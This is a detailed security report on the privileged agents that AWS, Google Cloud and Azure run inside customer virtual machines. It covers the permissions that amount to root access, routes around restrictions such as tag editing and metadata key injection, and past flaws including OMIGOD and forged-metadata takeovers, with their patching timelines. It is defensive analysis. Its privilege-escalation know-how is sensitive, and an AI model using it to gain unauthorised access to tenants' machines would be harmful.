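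State Manager repeats commands on a schedule. The tenant creates an "association", which links a document to a set of machines and a schedule. The agent checks for new associations itself. Companies use associations to keep software up to date or to restore settings that someone has changed.

An association can cover every managed machine in a region, including those created later. It also stays in effect after its creator logs off or loses their account. A tenant recovering from a break-in therefore has to look for unfamiliar associations as well as replace the stolen credentials. Azure Policy creates a similar risk because it can automatically add extensions to machines created later.

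### Routes that don't use the SSM Agent

Disabling the SSM Agent still leaves other ways to get into a machine through the control plane. One is user data, a short text that the tenant supplies when creating a machine and the guest reads from the metadata service. If the text contains a script, setup software in the guest runs it with administrator rights, normally only at the first boot. On Linux this software is usually cloud-init, which also sets up many Azure machines. AWS's *How do I install SSM Agent on an Amazon EC2 Linux instance* shows that the script can install the SSM Agent on an image that lacks it.

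Tenants can edit a machine's user data while it is stopped, and cloud-init can run scripts at every boot if configured to. Someone who can stop a machine, edit its user data and restart it may therefore be able to run code in it as root without any Systems Manager permission. The restart makes this easier to notice than a run command.

EC2 Instance Connect gives a user temporary SSH access. The user sends a public key to the control plane, which publishes it in the machine's metadata for 60 seconds. A small program in the guest passes the key to the SSH server, and the user logs in with the matching private key. The program comes with Amazon Linux and recent Ubuntu images and only looks up keys. Unlike Session Manager, this method needs an open SSH port, although AWS offers a private endpoint that avoids exposing the port to the internet.

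The EC2 serial console is available only on machines built on Nitro, AWS's current server design. It is off by default for every AWS account, and an administrator has to enable it in each region. On Linux, logging in then normally requires a user account with a password, which AWS's standard images don't have. As on Azure, there may be ways around this login, so the account-level setting is the stronger protection, as long as few people have permission to change it.

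| Route | Main permission | What the machine needs | Account in the guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run Command | ssm:SendCommand | Active SSM Agent | Root or SYSTEM |
| Session Manager | ssm:StartSession | Active SSM Agent | ssm-user, with administrator rights by default |
| State Manager | ssm:CreateAssociation | Active SSM Agent | Root or SYSTEM |
| User data | ec2:RunInstances for a new machine, or ec2:ModifyInstanceAttribute for a stopped one | Setup software and a boot | Root or a Windows administrator |
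| EC2 Instance Connect | ec2-instance-connect:SendSSHPublicKey | Key lookup program and a reachable SSH port | The user named in the request |
| EC2 serial console | ec2-instance-connect:SendSerialConsoleSSHPublicKey | Console enabled for the account | The user who logs in |

### How tenants can narrow these permissions

The permissions are separate, so if a tenant removes only ssm:SendCommand from a role, people with that role may still be able to open a shell or create an association. Tenants can also narrow most of these permissions with an IAM policy that specifies which SSM documents a person may use and which tags a machine must have.

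Restricting people to certain documents works best when the tenant has written each document for one job, such as restarting a web server. AWS's *Walkthrough* warns that a user who can run any of the predefined "AWS-" documents has administrator access to the machine. A custom document can have a similar weakness if it inserts the sender's free text into a command line, and it offers no protection if the sender can edit it.

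Using tags to control access has a similar problem. If junior engineers may send commands only to machines tagged as test servers, but can also change tags, they can tag a production machine as a test server and then send it a command. A tenant who controls access this way therefore has to restrict who can edit tags.

The tenant can limit Session Manager to certain types of session, such as allowing a shell but not port forwarding. Session settings can also end idle sessions, save a transcript, or start sessions as a named user with fewer rights than ssm-user. These settings are stored in an SSM document, and anyone who can edit it can turn transcripts off. Even when transcripts are on, they don't capture traffic that a user forwards through the machine.

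### Flaws in the SSM Agent

Some recent flaws in the agent weakened these limits. The agent names folders after plugin IDs, the names that a document gives to its steps, but one flaw was that it failed to reject IDs that pointed to other parts of the disk. Someone who created a document could therefore make the agent write folders and scripts in unintended places with root privileges, as Elad Beber of Cymulate explained in *Path Traversal Vulnerability in AWS SSM Agent's Plugin ID Validation*. Cymulate reported the flaw on 12 February 2025, and AWS fixed it on 5 March in version 3.3.1957.0, according to The Hacker News' *Amazon EC2 SSM Agent Flaw* (2025). The flaw probably gave attackers little new access in most accounts, since someone who can write and run a document can usually run a script as root anyway.

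In August 2026, AWS disclosed a similar mistake in the plugin that downloads files. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-81849* (2026), a user with permission to run only the AWS-DownloadContent document could give files in a storage bucket misleading names that made the agent write them anywhere on the machine as root. By overwriting an important file, the user might gain full control. OSV's *CVE-2026-81849* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the severity at 8.7 out of 10. The only remedy AWS offered was an update to version 3.3.4515.0. Some tenants had presumably relied on that narrow permission to limit what a user could do, although AWS's warning about predefined documents suggests that they shouldn't have.

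A flaw in port forwarding, disclosed on 10 September 2026, was more serious. The agent has a list of addresses to which users may not forward connections, including the metadata service. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-89049* (2026), the agent didn't recognise those addresses when a user wrote them in an equivalent form. A person with permission only to forward connections could therefore obtain the credentials of the machine's role and use them from elsewhere. The damage depended on the role, which might give access to storage and databases outside the machine.

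Security NEXT's *「AWS SSM Agent」に深刻な脆弱性* (2026) gives the SSM Agent flaw severity scores of 9.9 and 8.5 under two versions of the standard scale. It dates the corrected version, 3.3.4851.0, to 13 July, about two months before the disclosure. Tenants who updated the agent automatically should have had the fix before the flaw became public. AWS recommended that the others limit who could forward connections until they had updated.

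The agent also inherits flaws from the software used to build it. In April 2026, AWS's *ALAS2023-2026-1499* (2026) announced a new build of the agent for Amazon Linux because of two flaws in the tools for Go, the agent's programming language. In June, SUSE's *Security update for amazon-ssm-agent* (2026) listed well over a dozen vulnerabilities.

AWS recommends automatic updates, partly because its disk images can take up to two weeks to include a new version. But Systems Manager can update only the agents it manages. A dormant agent may therefore keep the version from its original image for years unless the operating system updates it, and it may still have that version's flaws when someone authorises the machine.

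## How Google Cloud runs code inside a virtual machine

Compute Engine is Google Cloud's virtual machine service. Its guest agent takes most of its instructions from the machine's metadata, so anyone who can edit the metadata can get administrator access by adding a login key or a startup script.

### Who can change the metadata

A tenant can set metadata for one machine or for a whole project, Google Cloud's unit for grouping a tenant's resources. The blog post *Enforcing the use of OS Login for accessing Linux VMs on Google Cloud* (2022) explains that the metadata service publishes the two sets separately and that software in the guest has to combine them. By convention, a machine's own setting overrides the project's.

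Editing one machine's metadata requires the permission compute.instances.setMetadata, and editing the project's requires compute.projects.setCommonInstanceMetadata. The Compute Instance Admin role includes both. Many machines have a service account, an identity their programs use to call other Google services. Code on the machine can act as that account, so people who edit such a machine's metadata also need the Service Account User role.

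Because these permissions amount to root access, Google Cloud recommends giving most people a view-only role across the project and granting administrator roles only on individual machines or for short periods.

### Adding a login key

The user adds a public key and a username to the metadata. The agent creates an account with that username, stores the public key in it and adds the account to a group called google-sudoers, whose members can run commands as root. The user then logs in over SSH with the matching private key.

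Adding an SSH key through metadata doesn't require a restart, but the user must be able to reach the machine's SSH port over the network. A key in the project's metadata works on every machine in the project except those that block project-wide keys, according to Google Cloud's *Add SSH keys to VMs*, so one edit can give someone root on hundreds of machines.

Google Cloud checks the user's permissions only when they add the key. If their employer later suspends their account, the key still works until somebody deletes it from the metadata. Users can give a key an expiry date, after which it can't open new connections, but an intruder has no reason to set one.

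Users can also choose any username. Someone who picks a name a colleague has already used on the machine is logged in to that colleague's account, which makes the machine's own records of who did what less reliable.

### Adding a startup script

A startup script lets a user run code on a machine without logging in to it. The user puts the script in the metadata or, if it is larger than 256 KB, puts it in Google's file storage service and adds its address to the metadata. The script runs the next time the machine boots with a network connection, and again at every boot until someone removes it.

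A user can change the startup script while the machine is running, which AWS doesn't allow for user data, and then restart the machine or wait for someone else to restart it. Google Cloud also supports shutdown scripts, which run when the machine stops.

If the script is kept in file storage, a person who can edit the file but not the metadata can still get their code to run as root after a restart. By default, project owners and editors can access the project's files, but they can usually edit the metadata anyway. The risk is greater when the tenant has opened the storage bucket to more people.

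A tenant can use the agent's configuration file to turn off startup scripts and login account management. Someone with only cloud permissions can't easily undo this, as with the similar setting in Azure's Linux agent.

### OS Login

OS Login replaces the login keys in the metadata with Google's central identity system. A tenant turns it on with a metadata setting, and the agent reconfigures the guest's SSH server to use OS Login. After that, the machine rejects keys from the metadata, according to Google Cloud's *Set up OS Login*.

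The main difference is that Google Cloud checks the user's permissions at every login. If a company suspends an employee's Google account, the employee can no longer log in through OS Login. Companies that manage staff identities with another provider have to make sure that suspending an employee there also suspends the Google account, because OS Login keeps working while that account is active.

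OS Login also lets tenants give people non-root access. The Compute OS Login role allows an ordinary login, and the Compute OS Admin Login role adds administrator rights. Tenants can require a second login factor, such as a prompt on the user's phone, and OS Login keeps an audit log of connections. OS Login doesn't work on Windows, Fedora CoreOS or version 16 of SUSE's enterprise Linux.

The weakness of OS Login is that anyone who can edit a machine's metadata can turn it off for that machine and add a key, even if the tenant has turned it on for the whole project. *Enforcing the use of OS Login for accessing Linux VMs on Google Cloud* recommends an organisation policy, a rule that the tenant's central administrators set above the level of individual projects. With the policy in place, Google Cloud rejected attempts to turn OS Login off, even from a project owner.

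The policy has no effect on startup scripts, so people who can edit the metadata can still get root at the next boot. OS Login also doesn't control local accounts whose keys an administrator added to the machine by hand. A tenant recovering from a break-in has to look for those accounts separately.

### The redesigned agent

Until 2025 the guest agent was a single process that handled everything from network set-up to login keys. A fault or a new feature in one part could affect all the others. Version 20250901.00 split the agent into several programs, which Google Cloud calls plugins, under a central process called the guest agent manager. Each plugin runs separately. The manager restarts any that crash and limits how much memory and processor time they can use.

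The core plugin does the work of the old agent, including handling login keys and network settings. Google Cloud says tenants can't disable the plugin. They can use a metadata setting to return to the old agent, but that agent does the same jobs. Tenants can still change many of these functions in the configuration file, and a root user can remove the agent altogether.

At boot and at least once a day, the agent also records its own version, the guest's operating system, and any software it detects from a list that includes MongoDB, Kubernetes and several Oracle and SAP products. A tenant can turn this off with another metadata setting.

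Linux distributions adopted the redesign at their own pace, so two machines on the same cloud may have quite different agents. *Please update to 20260115.00*, filed in Ubuntu's bug tracker, Launchpad, is a request to move Ubuntu straight from version 20250506.01, which predates the redesign, to a version from January 2026.

### VM Extension Manager

The other plugins are optional, and Google Cloud calls them extensions. Google's VM Extension Manager service manages them. *Simplify VM OS agent management at scale* (Suram and Columbus, 2026) announced a preview of the service on 5 January 2026.

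A tenant controls the service by writing policies. A policy names the extensions and selects the machines, for example by their labels. It also applies to matching machines that the tenant creates later. The tenant can keep an extension at one version or let the service install each new version. Deleting the policy removes the extension.

A policy for a single zone, one of the locations within a region, takes effect as soon as the machines are online. By default, a global policy rolls out across the zones over about five days, so that a faulty extension doesn't break every machine at once. Tenants can choose a faster rollout in emergencies, such as when a security patch is urgent.

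Google Cloud currently lists three supported extensions:

| Extension | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ops Agent | Collects logs and performance measurements |
| Extension for SAP | Monitors SAP's business software, which requires it on Google Cloud |
| Extension for Compute Workloads | Collects measurements from other software, such as Microsoft's SQL Server database |

None of these is a general tool for running scripts. Someone who can write extension policies can install Google's packages but can't use the service to run a script of their own, which Azure's Custom Script extension would allow. This limits what an intruder with a stolen account can do, but it offers little protection against Google, which supplies the packages and, unless the tenant fixes the version, decides when to update them.

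### The OS Config agent

The OS Config agent, a separate program from the guest agent, can run arbitrary scripts. It comes with many of Google's images and is part of VM Manager, an older service for patching and configuring machines. Ubuntu packages the two agents separately, and both packages needed a security update in 2024, according to Barbosa's *google-guest-agent and google-osconfig-agent security update and tests*.

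A tenant has to enable VM Manager before the agent does anything useful. They can then write OS policies, which describe the state a group of machines should be in. A policy can require certain packages or files, or it can contain one script that checks the machine and another that corrects it if the check fails. The agent repeats the check about once an hour, so OS policies work much like State Manager on AWS.

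VM Manager also runs patch jobs, which install operating-system updates and can run a script before and after. The agent has root privileges on Linux, so permission to create OS policies or patch jobs can amount to root access. Neither policies nor patch jobs need a restart to run code, unlike a startup script. A tenant who restricts only the metadata permissions may overlook this route.

### The serial console

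Reading a Google Cloud machine's serial output requires no special setting on the machine. Interactive access, which lets a user type into the machine's console, is off by default. A metadata setting called serial-port-enable turns it on for a machine or a project, and the machine's own setting overrides the project's.

Google's console gateway requires an SSH key that matches one in the metadata, and the guest then usually prompts for a username and password. According to Google Cloud's *Troubleshooting using the serial console*, the company's Linux images don't allow local users to log in with a password by default, but its Windows images do.

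Both checks are weak against someone who can edit the metadata. That person can turn on the console and add their own key. They can also use a startup script to create a local account with a password, a method Google's instructions give for locked-out administrators. The console also gives access to the program that starts Linux, so there may be ways around the password, as on Azure.

Google Cloud logs the start and end of every console session, including the username and the address the user connected from. It also logs failed attempts. These records can show that someone used the console, but probably not what they typed.

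Tenants who don't need the console can block it with an organisation policy, which takes effect immediately and overrides the metadata setting. Administrators can exempt individual projects from the policy, so tenants have to restrict who may grant exemptions.

### Forged metadata

Because the agent depends on metadata, an attacker who can impersonate the metadata service could make it follow their instructions, even without any permissions in the control plane.

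Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes three flaws that researchers found in OS Login in 2020. The flaws, disclosed on 19 June, let ordinary OS Login users become root because OS Login put them in groups with too many privileges. Members of one group could read a number in the system log that helped them forge network settings for the machine. Rapid7's *Ubuntu* (2020), an entry in the security company's vulnerability database, explains that they could then direct the machine to a false metadata service. Members of the other two groups could control container software and exploit it to change the machine's own files.

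Google removed the group memberships from public images created after version v20200506. Tenants with older machines could remove them by editing one file. Google (2021) awarded the researcher Chris Moberly $1,000 for a report on the forged network settings.

Another researcher, Imre Rad, extended Moberly's idea to attackers who had no account on the machine. Rad's advisory, *gcp dhcp takeover code exec* (2021), explains that the agent looked up the metadata service by name. The software that fetched the machine's network settings could change the address that name pointed to. It used predictable random numbers, so an attacker could forge the replies it was waiting for. The agent would then accept a root login key from the attacker's server.

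The attack was most practical from another machine on the same network. It could work from the internet only if the tenant's firewall was fully open, and even then it was slow and unreliable. Rad told SecurityWeek that targeted attacks were more likely than mass infections. Google received the report on 27 September 2020 but had not completely fixed the flaw when Rad published it on 25 June 2021. Google had blocked attacks from the internet by then, and it told Rad on 30 July that the remaining fixes were complete. Rad also checked the other major clouds and found them unaffected at the time.

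One of Rad's recommendations was to encrypt and authenticate the connection to the metadata service. Google Cloud now offers this through an HTTPS endpoint, but only on Shielded VMs, which have extra protection against tampering during startup.

According to Google Cloud's *About VM metadata*, the platform creates a root certificate for the machine, which the guest can use to recognise the real metadata service. It delivers the certificate through the machine's virtual firmware, so an attacker on the network can't replace it. The agent then obtains a second certificate, which identifies the machine to the service. That certificate is valid for seven days, and the agent renews it every 48 hours.

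Since version 20260228.00, the agent has set up these certificates by default. They stop an attacker from impersonating the metadata service or changing its replies on the way to the guest, but only for programs that use the encrypted address. The older, unencrypted address still provides the same metadata, according to Google Cloud's *View and query VM metadata*.

The HTTPS endpoint also doesn't protect against instructions from an intruder. If someone uses a stolen account to add a startup script, the metadata service will deliver it over the encrypted connection like any other. The endpoint can't protect a confidential VM from its operator either, because the operator runs the metadata service.

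It also doesn't protect the metadata from other software in the guest. Every program there can read the machine's certificate and therefore all the metadata, so Google Cloud recommends isolating programs that shouldn't have access. That isolation can fail, though. Google's 2021 awards included $31,337 for Bastien Chatelard, who found that programs in one of Google's container sandboxes could still reach the metadata service.

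Google's agent, like AWS's, can inherit flaws from the software used to build it. Mondoo's *This update for google-guest-agent fixes the following issue* records a SUSE update for a flaw in gRPC, a communication library, that could let a request bypass permission checks. Attackers may not have been able to exploit the flaw through the agent.

### The three clouds compared

The table shows the most direct way to run an arbitrary script on each cloud, but blocking it leaves other routes open. On Google Cloud, for instance, a tenant who turns off startup scripts still has to consider login keys and the OS Config agent.

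| | Azure | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default agent | Azure VM Agent, active from the first boot | SSM Agent on many images, usually inactive until the tenant authorises the machine | Guest agent on all public images, active from the first boot |
| Route for arbitrary scripts | Run Command | Run Command | Startup script, which runs at the next boot |
| Required permission | Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/runCommand/action or, for the managed form, Microsoft.Compute/virtualMachines/runCommand/write | ssm:SendCommand | compute.instances.setMetadata, plus the Service Account User role if the machine has a service account |
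| Serial console by default | Available if boot diagnostics is on | Off | Off |
| How to switch off the script route | Turn off extensions in the Linux agent's configuration file, or uninstall the agent on Windows | Stop or uninstall the agent | Turn off startup scripts in the agent's configuration file, or remove the agent |
| How to switch off the serial console | Disable it for the subscription, or turn off boot diagnostics for one machine | Leave the account-level setting off in every region | Block it with an organisation policy |

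## The case against unannounced agents: the OMIGOD flaws of 2021

Operators document most of the agents described so far, so tenants can look up what they do. In September 2021, researchers at Wiz disclosed four flaws in Open Management Infrastructure (OMI), a program that Azure had been installing on customers' Linux machines with almost no public documentation. OMI ran as root, and on some machines anyone who could reach it over the network could run commands as root without a password. Wiz named the flaws OMIGOD and used them to argue that unannounced agents are dangerous in themselves.

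### Wiz's argument

A company that buys software for its servers usually checks who wrote it, which network ports it opens and how it gets security fixes. OMI bypassed that process because Azure installed it automatically whenever a customer turned on certain services. According to Wiz's *“Secret” Agent Exposes Azure Customers To Unauthorized Code Execution* (2021), customers who agreed to log collection during setup had unknowingly agreed to OMI too. Azure's web portal didn't mention the program, so customers couldn't easily find out which of their machines had it.

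Tenants can't assess the risk of a program they don't know about, and they have no reason to follow its security notices or install its updates. They also can't refuse it. Tenants could avoid OMI only by giving up the service it came with, and most didn't know they were making that choice. Wiz's head of research, Shir Tamari, explained in TechTarget's *‘OMIGOD’ vulnerabilities put Azure customers at risk* that OMI was also hard to monitor because it produced few logs.

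A single flaw in a root program that a tenant doesn't know about can undo the protection they get from patching their own software promptly and giving each user only the access they need. The operator also installs the same program for thousands of customers, so one mistake exposes them all. This argument applies even to tenants who trust their operator completely and guard their cloud permissions well, because it doesn't depend on a dishonest operator or a stolen cloud account.

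It is also unclear who should fix such a program. Cloud companies describe security as a shared responsibility, in which the operator protects the hosts and the tenant protects what runs in the guest. The operator supplies the agent, but it runs in the guest, so this division doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Wiz's technical report *OMIGOD* asks whether the job belongs to a user who doesn't know the agent exists or to a cloud provider that arguably shouldn't have administrator rights on the machine.

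In *The cloud gray zone* (2022), Wiz mainly asks operators to be open about which agents they install. Despite the strong language, it has not called for operators to abolish agents.

### What OMI did and how it reached machines

OMI is the Linux counterpart of Windows Management Infrastructure, a part of Windows that lets administrators collect statistics from many machines and change their settings in a standard way. Microsoft created OMI and donated it in 2012 to The Open Group, an industry consortium, according to the news site Verdict. Microsoft employees continued to write most of its code.

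On Azure, OMI usually came inside a larger monitoring or configuration agent, which the Azure VM Agent installed as an extension. Wiz's list of affected services included Azure Automation, Log Analytics, Azure Diagnostics and HDInsight, a data-processing service. Wiz warned that the list was incomplete, and two days after the disclosure it added Container Insights because two outsiders had reported it. Microsoft's own list also included Azure Security Center and Azure Sentinel, so some customers got a vulnerable program running as root when they turned on a security product.

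OMI had two main processes. The server ran as root and carried out the work. The front end ran under a restricted account and received requests from users on the same machine or, if configured, from the network. Only programs running under the restricted account could contact the server directly.

Developers often divide software this way to keep untrusted input away from the code with the most power. But with this division, the server couldn't identify the sender of a request itself. It relied on a record that the front end attached to each message, containing the sender's user number and group number. On Linux, user number 0 is root.

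### The four flaws

CVE-2021-38647 was the most serious flaw, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. When someone connected over the network, OMI created a record for the connection and filled it with zeros, including the user number. A successful login then replaced the zeros with the person's real identity.

If a request contained credentials, OMI checked them and rejected wrong ones. If it contained none, OMI checked only whether an earlier login on the same connection had failed. A new connection had no earlier login, so OMI carried out the request under the identity in the record, which was still user 0, the root user.

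CVE-2021-38648 had a similar effect but a different cause. To exploit it, an attacker already had to be able to run programs on the machine. The front end had special rules for some types of message, such as login requests, and forwarded all others to the root server without checking whether the sender had logged in. If a user skipped the login, the identity record still contained zeros, and the server ran the user's command as root. This flaw affected all earlier versions of OMI, whether or not a network port was open.

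Both flaws depended on the same unsafe starting value. Wiz noted that the smallest fix for the remote flaw was to start the record with an invalid user number instead of zero. That would probably have contained the local flaw too.

CVE-2021-38645 was harder to exploit. The front end used the same code to handle messages from users and from the root server, and it didn't verify that a login result had come from the server. A local program could therefore impersonate the server and report that an attacker had logged in as root. The false result had to arrive before the real one, so Wiz's attack worked only after repeated attempts.

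CVE-2021-38649 also let a local user become root. Wiz's technical report explains the causes of the other three flaws but not of this one.

A fifth flaw, CVE-2022-29149, let local users bypass one of the repairs. Microsoft's patch for CVE-2021-38645 relied on a secret password that OMI's processes used to recognise each other's messages. Wiz's *Revisiting OMI* (2022) explains that OMI generated the password from its start time, which local users could find out. They could then work out the password and become root. Microsoft fixed the flaw in June 2022 by removing the password and redesigning how the processes communicated.

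### How many machines were at risk

Wiz found that more than 65% of the Azure customers it sampled were exposed, and estimated that the flaws affected thousands of customers and millions of machines. It called the sample small and didn't give its size. The 65% includes customers exposed to any of the four flaws, and most of them were probably exposed only to the local ones.

A remote attack required OMI to be listening on a network port, usually 5985, 5986 or 1270. OMI did this by default when someone installed it as a separate package or used it with Azure's configuration-management service or System Center Operations Manager, Microsoft's tool for managing a company's own servers. Most Azure services that used OMI, including Log Analytics, didn't open a port.

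Censys, a company that scans the internet, expected to find thousands of exposed machines. It first found 2.3 million with one of these ports open, but many other programs, including Windows' own remote-management software, use the same ports. When Censys tested for OMI itself, it found only 56 services that were likely to be vulnerable, most of them on Azure. A better test raised the number to 101, according to Censys' *Understanding the impact of OMIGOD (CVE-2021-38647)* (2021).

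But a scan from the internet can't find machines inside private networks. An intruder already inside a company's network could have used the remote flaw to move between internal machines. Alon Schindel of Wiz told The Record that his company had no way to scan for such attacks (*DDoS botnets, cryptominers target Azure systems after OMIGOD exploit goes public*, 2021). The Censys figures are therefore good evidence that mass takeovers from the internet were unlikely, but they are of little use in judging the danger to companies that already had an intruder.

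### From private report to public attack

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Wiz reports the four flaws to Microsoft |
| 12 to 23 July | Microsoft confirms them |
| 12 August | A change to OMI's public source code fixes all four |
| 8 September | Microsoft releases the corrected version, 1.6.8-1 |
| 14 September | Microsoft and Wiz disclose the flaws |
| 16 September | A working exploit appears on GitHub, and attacks begin that night |
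| 17 September | Microsoft starts to update affected Azure services |
| 29 September | Microsoft announces that it has patched Azure |

Publishing the code change in August was itself a mistake. The change was titled "Enhanced Security", and anyone who compared the old and new code could have worked out the flaws, but tenants had no official release to install for another 27 days.

It isn't clear whether anyone took advantage of this. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet scanning, saw scans of OMI-related ports rise slowly in September before the disclosure. About half of the scans came from researchers, so the rise is weak evidence of an attack.

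After the disclosure, Microsoft's initial instructions for fixing the flaws didn't work, because Azure's Linux machines weren't set up to download from the repository that held the corrected version. Microsoft revised the instructions the same day, after Wiz contacted it. But Azure kept installing the vulnerable version on new machines, and The Record reported that Microsoft took another three days to replace it. Some companies rebuilt their servers to get rid of the flaw, but the new ones had it too.

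Attackers were faster. Andrew Morris of the security company GreyNoise reported about ten malicious servers looking for vulnerable machines on the night of 16 September, and more than 100 by the next morning. The attackers used captured machines to mine cryptocurrency or flood websites with traffic. No source gives a reliable count of the victims, but the small number of exposed machines suggests that there weren't many. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has since also added the local flaw CVE-2021-38648 to its list of exploited flaws, according to cyber.trackr.live's *Microsoft Open Management Infrastructure (OMI) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*.

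### Who had to patch what

At first Microsoft left the updates to its customers. On 15 September, CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Azure OMI Agents* (2021) said that the Azure services that had installed OMI should also upgrade it, but advised the European Union's institutions to check that they had. A few days later Microsoft agreed to update six of the affected services itself and left users to update seven, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Azure users will have to patch these worrying security flaws*. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Security Update for Azure Linux Open Management Infrastructure* (2021) told organisations to apply both kinds of update and to restrict outside access to OMI's ports.

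Microsoft took on more of the work over the following two weeks. The table shows the final division of work for the main products, according to Microsoft's *Additional Guidance Regarding OMI Vulnerabilities within Azure VM Management Extensions* (2021).

| Where OMI ran | Most serious exposure | Who had to update it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate OMI package | Remote | Customer |
| System Center Operations Manager | Remote | Customer |
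| Azure's configuration-management extension, on Azure | Remote | Microsoft, or the customer if a machine still showed as vulnerable |
| The same software on a company's own servers | Remote | Customer |
| Log Analytics agent, on Azure | Local | Microsoft, or the customer if a machine still showed as vulnerable |
| Log Analytics agent on a company's own servers | Local | Customer |
| Azure Diagnostics | Local | Microsoft |
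| HDInsight | Local | Microsoft, or the customer if their settings had blocked the update |

Microsoft's updates didn't require a restart, and the company promised to notify all affected customers directly. It also explained how to look for signs of an attack, but the method only worked if the customer had already turned on detailed logging. When TechTarget asked whether Azure installed OMI without notice or consent, Microsoft did not comment.

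Much the same thing happened with the fifth flaw in June 2022. Microsoft told customers to update OMI by hand but gave little guidance on how to find it. Vulnerability scanners couldn't help much because the official record of the flaw didn't identify the OMI package. Wiz sampled large companies on Azure and found that few had installed the patch.

Wiz showed Microsoft that the flaw was exploitable, and Microsoft improved its advisory and notified affected customers. It also offered automatic upgrades for the three main agents that contained OMI, as Wiz's *Securing Azure middleware agents with new auto-patching capabilities* (2022) describes. Customers had to opt in, though, so this did little for those who still didn't know they had the software.

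### What replaced OMI

Microsoft has since retired OMI and most of the Azure software that depended on it. Microsoft says it withdrew the Linux version of its configuration-management extension on 30 September 2023 and has listed OMI itself as deprecated since 24 March 2025. The Log Analytics agent, which had put OMI on many machines, lost support on 31 August 2024. Its replacement, the Azure Monitor Agent, doesn't use OMI. Microsoft retired the Azure Diagnostics extension on 31 March 2026.

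Old copies can outlast these dates. Microsoft says that tenants can still install the Log Analytics agent as an extension, and the retirement doesn't apply to agents that report only to System Center Operations Manager. Microsoft's *How to remove a configuration and node from Automation State Configuration* says that disconnecting a Linux machine from the configuration service leaves OMI on the disk. A machine set up in 2021 and then forgotten may therefore still have OMI and lack the fixes for later flaws. stack.watch's *Microsoft Open Management Infrastructure* lists these flaws, including another remotely exploitable one from March 2024.

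The Azure Monitor Agent had a serious flaw of its own in August 2026. Microsoft has replaced a badly written program, but tenants still depend on a privileged agent and its updates.

### The catalogue of operator-installed software

Wiz suspected that other clouds had similar agents. At the RSA Conference in June 2022, it launched the Cloud Middleware Dataset, a public GitHub catalogue of the software that cloud operators install in their customers' machines. Anyone can contribute, and Wiz thought there were probably more agents to find. The table shows the entries that Dark Reading reported at the launch.

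| Cloud | Software in the catalogue | Past flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | OMI, Linux guest agent, Operations Management Suite, dependency agent, pipelines agent, RD Agent | Besides OMIGOD, a 2019 flaw in the guest agent exposed protected system memory to ordinary programs |
| AWS | SSM Agent, PV Drivers, ECS container agent, EC2 Hibernation Initialization Agent | A 2022 flaw in the SSM Agent let a local user become root |
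| Google Cloud | Guest agent, OS Config agent, Accounts Daemon (part of OS Login) | Flaws in the OS Config agent and Accounts Daemon, both since fixed, let local users gain privileges |

The catalogue shows that all three operators put privileged software in their customers' machines and that this software has had flaws on every cloud. It is weaker evidence that the operators hide the software. AWS, for example, documents the SSM Agent at length, so tenants who don't know about it mostly haven't looked. OMI was a much clearer case of an operator failing to notify customers properly.

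The catalogue also suggests that the remote OMI flaw was unusual. The other flaws that Dark Reading mentioned required an attacker to already have some access to the machine. There have been exceptions, such as the forged-metadata attack on Google's agent.

Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, suggested that companies ask their cloud provider who owns the agents on their machines, how to detect them, whether they have known flaws and how they get updates. In SiliconANGLE's *‘OMIGOD’ Microsoft Azure vulnerabilities expose users to hacking* (2021), Tim Mackey of the software company Synopsys argued that companies should also consider management agents when they work out how an attacker might get into their systems.

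### Default agents, poor code or poor notice

The most alarming part of OMIGOD, root access with a single request, supports Wiz's argument less than it first appears to. This remote flaw was an elementary programming mistake that would have been just as dangerous in a program tenants had chosen themselves, and many of the people most exposed to it had chosen OMI. OMI opened a network port by default when a company deliberately installed the separate package or System Center, but usually not when Azure quietly installed it for log collection. Quiet installation and an open port coincided mainly in Azure's configuration-management service.

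Poor notice explains more of what happened after the disclosure. Tenants who knew about OMI could check their machines on 14 September and update them or close the ports before the attacks began. The others depended on Microsoft, which needed about two more weeks to finish updating Azure.

But telling customers about an agent isn't enough. By the summer of 2022, Microsoft had documented OMI and OMIGOD had been in the news for months, yet many large companies still hadn't installed the new patch. Documenting an agent is of little use if the portal and the company's scanners don't show which machines have it. Even a complete list helps only tenants with the staff to act on it.

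The problem was so widespread because the default installation put OMI on machines whose owners would never have chosen it and might not have needed it. Better code makes flaws rarer but doesn't eliminate them, as the recent flaws in the Azure and AWS agents show. A tenant who removes an unused agent is therefore safer, however well its developers wrote it. The case for removal is weaker if the agent also installs the machine's security updates and the tenant has no other reliable way to install them.

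### Patching speed in 2025 and 2026

Vendors' record of fixing agent flaws since then is mixed. Microsoft took 14 weeks to release a corrected version of OMI after Wiz's report. AWS fixed the 2025 folder flaw in its SSM Agent in three weeks, and it released the fix for the 2026 port-forwarding flaw well before disclosing it. Microsoft took about four months to fix the flaw that Cymulate found in the Azure Arc agent.

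These periods end when a fix becomes available, but a particular machine may get it much later, as with Azure's delayed extension updates and AWS's dormant agents. There are few public figures on how quickly tenants' machines receive agent fixes, so it's hard to tell how much the situation has improved since Wiz's findings of 2022.

AI has increased the number of flaws that need fixing. *Cloud Vulnerabilities Surge Fourfold in Less Than a Year* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the median number of serious flaws in a cloud workload rose from four in May 2026 to 14 in June and 16 in November. The figures come from the monitoring company Datadog, which attributes the rise to the most capable AI models. The figures cover software libraries inside customers' applications, not guest agents.

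They also don't measure how soon attackers exploit a flaw after its fix appears. AI has probably shortened that time, because attackers can use it to compare two versions of a program and find what the developers fixed. In 2021, attacks began two days after the disclosure without much help from AI, but the remote flaw was exceptionally simple. AI is likely to make more difference with complicated flaws such as CVE-2021-38645, which used to require a skilled researcher. It also makes it much riskier to publish a fix before warning tenants. The code change of August 2021 was public for a month before anyone warned them. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) concludes that AI has changed the speed and scale of cloud security but not its fundamentals.

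Faster attacks strengthen the case for automatic updates, since few tenants can find and patch an obscure agent within two days. But automatic updates can spread malicious code if an attacker takes over the source. Datadog found that 60% of organisations were running software library versions less than a day old. It recommends waiting briefly before installing new versions, because other users usually discover hijacked ones within hours. This risk is probably smaller for an operator's agent than for public libraries, because the agent comes from a single company with its own release checks. Google Cloud's gradual rollout of extensions is a reasonable compromise.

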